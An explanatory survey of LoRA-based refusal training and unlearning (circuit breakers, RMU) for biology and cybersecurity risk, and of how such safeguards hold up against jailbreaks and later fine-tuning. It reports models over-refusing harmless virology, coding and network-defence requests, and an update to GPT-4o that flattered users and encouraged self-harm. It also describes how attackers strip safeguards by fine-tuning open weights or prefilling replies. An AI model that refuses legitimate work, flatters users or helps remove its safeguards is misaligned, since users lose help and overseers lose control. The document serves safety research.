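# Low-rank fine-tuning that makes language models refuse or fail in dangerous domains, and whether it survives further fine-tuning

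## What is low-rank refusal training, and what would count as robust?

Low-rank refusal training teaches a language model to decline dangerous requests by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a modern model, that determine what text the model produces. Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Most of these examples pair a harmful request with a reply that declines it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) train on such a set in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*.

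Developers can train a model to refuse by fine-tuning all of its weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) typically trains less than one per cent as many weights. Researchers also use LoRA to make a model fail at a dangerous subject instead of declining to discuss it. Both safeguards consist of weights, which further training can change. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own invoices may weaken the refusals by accident, and someone who wants help with a weapon may remove them deliberately.

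### Why biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

Models refuse many things, but developers worry most about a few subjects in which a model's help could contribute to mass harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. The three most common threats in those policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Chemical weapons usually share a heading with biological ones, as in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's framework mentions both the possible cures and discoveries and the lower barriers to making a weapon.

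Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its then unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

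All three subjects are dual-use: the same dangerous knowledge also serves a vaccine laboratory or a network defender, so a yes-or-no refusal is too crude. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes a method OpenAI used in GPT-5, points out that a biology question may be harmless to answer in outline and dangerous to answer in full. The method trains the model on the safety of its answer, so that it gives the permissible part of a reply to a dual-use question. Most research on LoRA and refusals uses an older and simpler target, the flat refusal.

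### Unwilling and unable

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request, but not necessarily what the model can do. A model is *unwilling* if it declines to explain a toxin's synthesis but would explain it correctly if the refusal were bypassed. It is *unable* if its answer would be useless even then. These terms describe behaviour, not motives.

The difference matters because clever prompts, known as jailbreaks, have often overcome refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, make this the main argument for unlearning, which is training meant to remove or disable a model's knowledge of a subject. They reason that a jailbreak gains little if the model has no usable knowledge to reveal. They also note that a model may keep the knowledge without showing it, which an observer can easily mistake for having lost it. One check is to train a simple classifier, called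 a probe, on the model's internal activity and see whether it can pick out the right answers.

Making a model unable to answer also leaves a gap, because the model can still use information supplied in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data without most of the text relevant to biological threats. The models did poorly on questions about the subject, but answered them well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool might find such passages on its own. Inability is also worse for legitimate users than refusal, because the developer can't restore the knowledge by changing a policy or verifying a user's identity. Li and colleagues suggest keeping an unrestricted copy for approved virologists and security professionals, but this only works while the developer controls access.

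### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. At each step a layer of the model takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W, and passes the result along. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W and learning a correction to it:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W. The number r is the rank, which the developer picks in advance. The constant α scales the correction, and dividing α by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes.

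Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before. The training program then gives the model a harmful request, computes the probability the model assigns to the desired refusal, and adjusts A and B slightly to raise that probability, leaving W unchanged. It repeats this over the whole set of examples. Usually many of the model's matrices each get their own A and B, and together these make up the adapter.

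At r = 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. Multiplying A by the input x gives one number, which measures how far x points in one particular direction. The adapter scales B by that number and adds the result to the layer's output. A rank-1 adapter can therefore react to one direction in the layer's input and push the output along one line, while a rank-16 adapter has sixteen such row-column pairs to combine. Xue and Mirzasoleiman hypothesise that declining a harmful request is a simple enough behaviour to need very few pairs, and that using so few should disturb the rest of what the model has learned less.

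The savings follow from the shapes. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, the adapter for one matrix has r times (inputs plus outputs) weights. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size:

| | Weights trained | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | about 0.8% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | about 0.05% |

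These figures count the parameters that training can set freely. They don't measure the size of the change to the weights. A rank-1 adapter can change all 16.8 million entries of W', but those changes are all determined by 8,192 numbers.

On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues applied rank-4 updates to two kinds of weight matrix and cut the file they saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, mostly because the training program no longer had to keep running statistics for the frozen weights. The same method can reduce storage and memory use whether someone is training a model to refuse or training it to stop refusing.

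A developer can store the adapter as a separate file and apply it when the model runs, or merge it by computing W' once and saving that in place of W. A merged model runs as fast as the original, while a separate adapter can be swapped for another. For a safeguard, the choice depends on who holds the files. If the model runs on a company's own servers, users can't remove a separate adapter. If the weights are open, meaning that anyone can download, run and change them, a user can restore the original model without any training by leaving the separate adapter out. Merging prevents this only if the original W is not already public, and a merged model can still be fine-tuned further.

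### Who does the later training

Calling a safeguard robust means little unless we also say who trains the model afterwards and how much. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing whether safeguards survive changes to a model, separates accidental from malicious tampering. If we also consider whose computers run the training, there are three situations.

In the mildest case, which researchers call benign fine-tuning, a user fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and its refusals weaken as a side effect. If the user downloaded the model, the developer can rely only on what it did to the model before release and any advice it published. But nobody is trying to break the safeguard, and the user may be willing to test the fine-tuned model and restore any lost refusals. The safeguard only has to survive ordinary training on ordinary data.

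When a provider offers fine-tuning as a service, the customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and hosts the finished model. This gives the provider, as defender, most of the control. It can inspect the data, mix in refusal examples, restrict how the weights change, test the model afterwards, decline to serve it, and monitor how people use it. Hossain and colleagues observe that defences applied during or after fine-tuning presuppose this kind of central control. However, the customer still chooses the data, and a malicious customer may disguise it to get past the provider's checks.

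The hardest case is harmful fine-tuning of downloaded weights, because the developer's control ends at release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that users can then switch off external filters, and that no one can monitor use centrally or recall the copies. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company deliberately fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity before release to judge the risk of releasing it.

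Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard in this last situation, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) adds that protections applied after the main training are often easy to undo, though the effort varies and is not always clear. Robustness here means how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard. Papers usually measure this in update steps, which can make a defence look stronger than it is, because Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say that finding suitable data may be the larger obstacle, but that this is also unclear.

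### What the scores measure

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Many researchers count refusals by searching for stock phrases. The list in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) includes "I cannot" and "unethical", but also "However", which can appear in a complete answer. Gibberish contains none of the phrases, so this method counts it as compliance.

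In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared automated graders with human raters. Five people rated how far jailbroken answers met the harmful request, giving 1,361 ratings, which were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Phrase-matching, one of the automated graders, overstated the harm by 0.48 on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking.

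Refusal rates have a further weakness in biology, because a high rate can reflect sensitivity to particular words. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested 16 pairings of a model with the software that runs it as an agent, found that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on its biology. A model might refuse a task that contained flagged keywords but accept one that hid a hazard in a protein structure file.

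The StrongREJECT score is Souly and colleagues' replacement. A second language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and marks it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The marks are then put on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that complies but contains nothing specific or convincing. An answer rated 4 out of 5 for specificity and 3 out of 5 for conviction scores 0.625. This grader had an average bias of 0.01 against the human ratings and a rank correlation of 0.85 with them, much better than phrase-matching.

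The requests that come with the score are less well suited to weapons research. The 313 requests fall into six categories, such as hate, disinformation and violence, and none is for biological or chemical weapons. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, which keeps the benchmark safe to publish. A low score is decent evidence that a model declines harmful requests in general, but a high score does not show that it could help build anything difficult. Some papers use the requests without the grader. Xue and Mirzasoleiman put the StrongREJECT questions to their models but had a separate safety classifier judge the replies, so their safety figures are not StrongREJECT scores.

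The standard test of dangerous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues commissioned 4,157 four-choice questions for over $200,000; the version that *ICCU* (2026) describes has 3,668, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover precursors to the dangerous knowledge and closely related topics, because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would be a hazard. To check whether this substitution works for biology, Li and colleagues also tested their models on 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive. The models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

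A low WMDP score is more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot answer the questions probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, while a model that can answer them may still be unable to put the steps together. The test also bypasses refusals almost entirely, because the standard scoring method counts whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable as its answer. A model with thorough refusal training could therefore decline every such question in conversation and still score well.

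The questions have flaws too. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, so they also used a subset of 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer choices alone. In cybersecurity, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human reviewers checked 128 sampled questions and found 20 that did not test dangerous knowledge. It estimates that perfect unlearning would leave the model it studied at about 30%, not 25%. *SHRED* (2026) found that only 46% of the correct cybersecurity answers shared even one longer keyword with the texts researchers use for unlearning, compared with 93% in biology, and that many of the matches were coincidences. A method may therefore do badly on WMDP-Cyber partly because its training material never covered the questions.

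### Reading harm and ability together

These numbers mean little without a test of general ability, usually MMLU (about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. An overall average can hide damage in particular subjects, so O'Brien and colleagues report ordinary biology separately from unrelated subjects.

Early unlearning results show why this is needed. Li and colleagues applied an existing method called SSD to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. Its WMDP-Cyber accuracy fell from 42.9% to 34.0%, but its MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.5% to 41.5%. Another method, LLMU, lowered the cybersecurity score by less than five points and cut the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00. Both methods made the model worse at nearly everything, with little selective forgetting.

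Damage can also make an attack look more successful than it was. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the fine-tuning that most raised Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score, with no other condition, the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy dropped from 59% to 18%. The model complied with harmful requests and scored as dangerous, but it had lost much of the competence that would make its compliance useful. The StrongREJECT grader penalises vague answers, but it cannot fully correct for the lost competence, probably because its questions are easy enough for a badly damaged model to answer plausibly.

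Hossain and colleagues therefore count only attacks that leave the model's MMLU-Pro score within a relative 10% of its starting value. When that score fell further, scores on their tests of coding, mathematics, conversation and instruction-following usually fell by at least as much, so MMLU-Pro is a fair proxy for the others. The cut-off is still a convention, and they concede that a successful attack need not always preserve general ability. An attacker with one narrow use in mind might accept a model that has become worse at everything else.

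## How well does a small update teach a model to refuse?

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, can learn to refuse from about a thousand examples, but this training can also weaken their other abilities. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Safety Tax*, which gave it its name. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training.

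Huang and colleagues started from s1.1-32B, an open-weight model. Other researchers had made it by training an ordinary chat model on worked solutions to hard problems, which improved its reasoning but weakened its refusals. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned all of its weights on 1,000 harmful requests and their replies, taken from one of two datasets. Each reply in DirectRefusal is a fixed one-line thought followed by a refusal, while the replies in SafeChain begin with long reasoning.

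| Stage of training | Harmful replies | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful replies, but the resulting model reasoned worse than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only seven points, but almost a third of the replies were still harmful. On another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the score on a science test by eight points and did not reduce harmful replies.

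### Refusal with the reasoning intact

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether LoRA could avoid the tax. They used three open-weight models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on the output of its reasoning model R1. The refusal data was again DirectRefusal, where the one-line thought is "I should not answer this question!"

The researchers trained all the weights of one copy of each model for five passes through the data, and trained a LoRA adapter on another copy for ten passes. The adapter had rank 1 and changed only the MLP matrices, the part of each layer that processes each position in the text separately. They saved and tested a version of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass.

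They measured safety with the StrongREJECT questions and used the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B to judge the replies. The safety score must be the share of replies judged safe, because safer models score higher in the plots, although they define it in the text as the share judged harmful. They measured reasoning with AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programming tasks). They sampled eight answers to each question and averaged the share that were right.

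Xue and Mirzasoleiman give the results as plots, with few exact figures. At 7B, the best LoRA checkpoints beat the original model on every reasoning test, and their safety scores were on average about 0.03 below those of full fine-tuning. At 14B, LoRA was about as safe as full fine-tuning and reasoned slightly worse than the original model. Harmful questions from a second dataset, BeaverTails, showed the same pattern. Picking the best of ten checkpoints by their test scores slightly inflates LoRA's results, especially on AIME, which has only 30 questions, but the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is too consistent across the tests for this selection to explain it.

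The fully fine-tuned model probably kept some of the coding ability it appeared to lose. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention in an appendix that it often refused to do the programming tasks. The standard test software wrote the opening words of each answer, which pushed the model into producing code and hid the refusals, so they removed those words. Refusals and wrong answers are counted together as failures in the scores, so the safety tax on coding is partly over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests.

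### Why a few directions might be enough

Earlier research had found that one direction, or a handful, in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses, which is why Xue and Mirzasoleiman expected a low rank to be enough. They suspect that the safety tax comes from the many other changes that full fine-tuning makes. To see how widely the changes spread, they calculated their stable rank. Any matrix acts along a set of independent directions with different strengths, called singular values and written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from the largest down. Then

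stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

If ten directions are equally strong and the rest are zero, the stable rank is 10. If one direction dominates, the stable rank is close to 1 no matter how many weak directions there are, whereas ordinary rank counts each weak direction as much as the strong one.

For the 14B model, full fine-tuning produced weight changes with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. A rank-1 adapter's change always has a stable rank of 1. A stable rank of 40 to 100 is small compared with the thousands of directions available in most of these matrices, but it is far more than refusal seems to require.

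This is suggestive, but stable rank measures only how spread out a change is, not which part of it did the damage. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on models without reasoning training. The LoRA updates were larger in most layers yet did less harm to general ability, so the size of the change can't explain the difference. They attribute it to the direction of the changes. The main directions of the LoRA updates overlapped very little with those of the original weights (typically below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical), while the overlap for full fine-tuning was more than 0.4.

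Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found less overlap with LoRA, though sometimes only slightly less. They tried to reduce it further by penalizing overlap during training, but this did not reliably help. They also tried removing the overlapping part of the adapter after training, which made the model less safe until they scaled up the rest. The model then did slightly better than ordinary LoRA on three tests and slightly worse on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. These weak results suggest that overlap is not the main cause of the safety tax.

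A simpler explanation for why so little training is enough may be that the adapter only has to restore behaviour the model already has. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* reports that reasoning training masks a model's earlier safety behaviour without removing it, and that LoRA adapters on a few layers brought it back in four reasoning models without harming their reasoning.

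### Rank, module and layer

After finding that rank 1 worked, Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied the adapter on the 14B model to see which design choices mattered. Higher ranks did not help, and reasoning scores declined as the rank rose, slightly up to rank 8 and more after that. When they compared checkpoints from all ten passes, rank 1 gave the best combination of safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA.

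Safety fell noticeably between rank 4 and rank 64, then recovered with full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to optimise. The scaling factor α/r may also have contributed. They list α as 16, so the factor drops from 16 at rank 1 to 0.25 at rank 64, and a smaller factor can slow learning. Mou and colleagues also saw safety weaken at high ranks, but in their models very low ranks reduced general ability slightly more than higher ranks did. Both groups found that a low rank is enough, but the evidence for rank 1 specifically comes from a single model.

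Also adapting the attention matrices, which carry information between positions in the text, made little difference. In the MLP, the up projection expands the layer's list of numbers, the gate projection controls how much of each expanded number passes through, and the down projection compresses the result. An adapter on the up projection alone did as well as one on all three, and better on the coding tests. An adapter on the gate or down projection alone did worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman don't know why the up projection works better than the other two.

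They also placed adapters on only 16 of the model's 48 layers. Adapting layers 17 to 32 worked about as well as adapting every layer on AIME and GPQA, and slightly worse on coding. Earlier and later blocks of 16 were clearly worse. This fits the earlier work on refusal directions, which found them most prominent in the middle of the network.

### When a rank that is too large does little harm

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analyse a much simpler system in which they can prove when LoRA should work. A single matrix that already fits one linear-regression task perfectly is trained on a second. The first task stands in for reasoning and the second for refusal. The two tasks depend on separate directions in the input, apart from a little noise.

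Full fine-tuning, run to convergence, produces the ideal matrix for the new task and keeps nothing of the old one. Its error on the old task is at least as large as that of a model that always outputs zero. LoRA with rank r can change only r directions, so most of the old matrix stays intact. But if the new task is spread over many more than r directions, LoRA fails to learn it.

The interesting case is a rank that is too high. Suppose the new task needs r_new directions and the adapter has more. Training does not leave the spare ones unused. The old matrix turns noise in the new task's inputs into small errors, and training can reduce these by deleting the strongest directions of the old matrix. Up to a negligible term, the damage to the old task is at most proportional to

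(r − r_new) / (stable rank of the old task's matrix)

A complex ability is safer because the formula divides by the old task's stable rank. Deleting two or three strong directions destroys an ability that rests mostly on them, but removes only a small part of one spread over a hundred. In their simulations, Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave the old task a stable rank of 1.2, 15.5 or 118.5. By the formula, three spare directions could cause up to 19% of the maximum error at 15.5 but only 2.5% at 118.5. At 1.2, they found no rank that worked for both tasks.

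On this account, LoRA suits reasoning models because reasoning is high-dimensional and refusal is low-dimensional. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not measure either dimension. They consider it plausible that reasoning is high-dimensional, and they infer that refusal is low-dimensional from the work on refusal directions. Their simplified system also overstates the damage from full fine-tuning, which reduced their actual models' reasoning without wiping it out, and it doesn't predict the drop in safety at intermediate ranks.

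### Chat models, jailbreaks and later training

If the theory is right, LoRA should help less when the ability it has to preserve is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, and measured its general ability on three language-understanding tasks. LoRA lost its advantage and no longer balanced safety and ability well.

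Mou and colleagues got a very different result on larger instruction-tuned models. They used 4,000 pairs of a jailbreak and a safe reply, and for comparison also mixed in 12,000 general examples. For Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| All weights, refusals only | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| All weights, refusals and general data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
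| LoRA, refusals only | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

LoRA kept nearly all of the model's general ability without a retain set, the harmless examples that developers usually mix in to preserve it. The fully fine-tuned model scored 9.3% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it can't simply have forgotten the answers. Mou and colleagues read replies from such models and found that the models often refused harmless instructions.

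The two studies are hard to reconcile because they differ in model size, refusal data and the abilities tested. Mou and colleagues used models about five times larger and tested knowledge, mathematics and code, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman used simpler comprehension tasks. The results may depend on the complexity of the tested ability rather than on whether the model had reasoning training. Results from one 1.5B model are also weak evidence for a general limit.

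Xue and Mirzasoleiman excluded jailbreaks and asked their harmful questions plainly. Mou and colleagues tested jailbreaks, and LoRA sometimes protected models clearly less well than full fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B, 7.8% of jailbreak attempts in one benchmark succeeded after LoRA training, compared with 0.05% after full fine-tuning on the same refusals.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also didn't fine-tune their models again after the refusal training, so they have no evidence on whether the refusals would last. Mou and colleagues continued training, but only on more refusals. They added new kinds of jailbreak over three rounds, and the jailbreak success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 10.8%, 5.8% and then 1.5%. This shows that a developer can keep updating a LoRA safeguard, but they didn't test whether the safeguard survives when someone trains the model for another purpose.

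### Refusing too much

A model can keep its reasoning scores and still refuse many harmless requests, because mathematics problems rarely sound dangerous. Xue and Mirzasoleiman noticed over-refusal in the coding tasks but did not otherwise test for it. The usual test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse many safe ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-32 adapter on Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about politics. Refusals of the targeted requests rose from 9% to 85%. Unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26% to 0.14%, although the training data covered only politics. But the same model refused 74% of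 the safe XSTest prompts, up from 2%.

In López-Ávila and colleagues' experiments, over-refusal depended on the training data. The low rank did not cause it, since an earlier method they cite used the same model and rank and refused only 1.2% of the XSTest prompts. In one comparison, they replaced another model's answers in the harmless examples with answers from the model they were training, which cut over-refusal from 15% to 5%. They also added pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. On held-out pairs, refusals of the harmless request fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of the harmful one fell only from 92% to 88%.

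### Refusing only biology or cybersecurity

Most evidence on low-rank refusal training concerns harmful requests in general. Few published studies train models to refuse in biology or cybersecurity alone, and their results suggest that the refusals are hard to confine to those domains.

For biology, Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, trained Qwen2.5-14B to refuse questions they had generated from hazardous texts, with a retain set to protect other subjects. The model's score on the biology part of WMDP fell from 79.2% to 1.9%, below chance because it declined to choose an answer. Its average on ordinary biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell from 79.7% to 47.9%, and it refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. Results varied widely between runs. Lee and colleagues compared kinds of training data but did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so a low-rank update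 might do less damage. But the result of López-Ávila and colleagues gives no reason to expect that low rank alone would keep refusals within one subject.

Lee and colleagues instead put a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training text, then train the model to give the dangerous answer when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. They reason that a model can tell similar questions apart better if it has learned the answers. The trained model refused 33 of the 166 virology questions, kept its general average at 74.2%, and scored 17.9% on WMDP. The method depends on nobody outside the company having the weights, so it cannot be used for open-weight models.

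Refusals also spread between categories of harm. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes edits to the weights of Gemma-3-4B, each meant to make it refuse one category. An edit for sexual content raised refusals of crime-related requests from 64% to 92%, almost exactly as much as the edit for crime did. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues trained a 7B model only on safe replies to harassment requests, after filtering out any that also involved weapons. The model still became safer on a broad benchmark that includes chemical and biological weapons. A developer may therefore get some protection in subjects the training never covered, but also refusals it didn't intend.

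In cybersecurity, *PurpCode* (2025) shows that broad over-refusal is avoidable. It taught a 32B coding model explicit safety rules, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. The model answered more than 90% of harmless prompts that contained alarming security terms. Its training was more elaborate than fine-tuning on refusals.

Studies of how often models refuse legitimate researchers have tested finished products, where the model's own training is only one cause of refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology, and refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. Most of these refusals came from the providers' separate filters. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model itself declined 4%. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design requests, and refusal rates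 ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at separating risky requests from harmless ones, but it ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

Network defenders have a similar problem because they use the same vocabulary as attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests from a student competition in defending live computer systems and tested three models from 2024. The models refused or evaded 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of those about making a system more secure. Among requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", the refusal rate was 50% when users said the work was authorised and 28.7% when they didn't.

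## Can a small update make a model unable to help?

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but usually leaves it able to answer them. Two methods from 2024 try to remove that ability by changing the model's internal activations on dangerous text, so that a harmful answer becomes incoherent even if the model starts to give one. Representation rerouting, better known as circuit breakers, does this with LoRA adapters and targets harmful answers in general. RMU, which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark, retrains a few layers directly and targets one subject at a time.

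### Rerouting harmful text

At each layer, a language model represents every position in a text as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that there are endless ways to trick a model into writing something harmful, but the representations involved in writing it are much the same each time. A developer who changes those representations should therefore not need to foresee every trick.

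The training uses two sets of text. The harmful set, which Zou and colleagues call the circuit breaker set, holds harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safeguards. The retain set holds ordinary conversations and the safe questions from XSTest. Llama-3-8B already refused harmful requests, and when a model refuses, it doesn't produce the representations of a harmful answer. For such models, the researchers recommend keeping the harmful answers and leaving out the requests. They also added refusals to Llama's retain set so that the training would not erase the model's existing tendency to refuse.

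At every step, the training program runs the same text through the frozen original model and through a copy with LoRA adapters. For harmful text it compares the two representations, u from the original and v from the copy:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(u, v)), where cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Real representations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the original vector is (1, 0) and the adapted one is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so the cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the loss is also 0.6. Training turns the adapted vector away from the original until it reaches (0, 1), where the two are perpendicular and the loss is zero. Because the loss is cut off at zero, it is also zero for vectors past a right angle, such as (−0.6, 0.8), so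 training doesn't turn the vector any further. Without the cut-off, training would keep turning it towards (−1, 0), the opposite of the original.

For text in the retain set, such as a harmless conversation, the loss is the distance between the two vectors. For the same pair, it would be √(0.4² + 0.8²), or about 0.89, and it would reach zero only when the adapted vector returned to (1, 0).

The program adds the two losses with weights that change during training. At step t of T,

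total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

Zou and colleagues set α to 10 for Llama-3-8B, so the rerouting loss starts with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with a weight of 0, and both end at 5. Early training mostly disrupts the model's representations of harmful text, and later training puts more weight on preserving everything else.

They measured the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters on all the weight matrices up to layer 20. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU. They chose LoRA over changing the weights directly because it made training more stable and preserved the model's other behaviour better.

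The rerouting loss pushes the vector away from its old direction but doesn't specify a new one. A model that starts on a harmful answer may therefore end up producing gibberish instead of a polite refusal. When Zou and colleagues counted refusals of harmless requests, they looked for improbable text as well as the usual refusal phrases.

### Results against jailbreaks

Zou and colleagues published their results in June 2024. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and measured how often each model complied:

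| | Llama-3-8B, before | After | Mistral-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all attacks | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| Attacks that begin the model's reply for it | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Attacks on internal representations | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
| Conversation score | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Average on six ability tests | 68.8% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |

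The average covers ten conditions, including plain requests with no attack. The second and third rows are the most informative because these attacks get around the refusal altogether, and Llama-3-8B's refusal training barely protected it against them. For comparison, the researchers tested an existing Mistral model trained to resist one type of jailbreak. It resisted that type slightly better than the rerouted model did, but its average was 31.7% and its conversation score was only 6.00.

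Rerouting caused some over-refusal. On 500 harmless requests from real ChatGPT users, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%.

The protection also depended on the training examples. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, and each model was best protected in the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category of harmful and illegal activities carried over to the other categories better than training on cybercrime. A developer worried about biological weapons would probably have to include biology in the harmful training examples.

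Zou and colleagues also trained a classifier to monitor the model's representations and stop the answer when it detected harmful text. In a smaller comparison of five conditions on Llama-3-8B, this cut the attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The test was easier for the classifier because none of the attacks were designed to evade it. Like other external filters, it protects only a hosted model.

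These experiments tested attacks through the prompt and the model's internal activity. None fine-tuned the protected model, so the low attack success rates don't show what would happen to an open-weight model after further training. Comparative tests under fine-tuning, such as TamperBench, came later.

### RMU

Rerouting disrupts harmful answers, whereas RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is meant to remove the knowledge behind them. RMU is the older method, and Zou and colleagues built on it. Li and colleagues call it Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT) in one version of their paper.

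RMU also compares an updated model with a frozen original, at a single layer. Write M(x) for the original model's representation of a text x, and M′(x) for the updated model's. For hazardous text,

forget loss = ‖M′(x) − (M(x) + c·h)‖²

The double bars mean vector length, so this expression is a squared distance. The vector h gives the direction to push, and c sets how far. In the CUT version, h comes from two short prompts, one telling the model it is a novice at a topic and the other telling it it is an expert. Subtracting the expert representation from the novice one gives a direction that should represent not knowing the topic.

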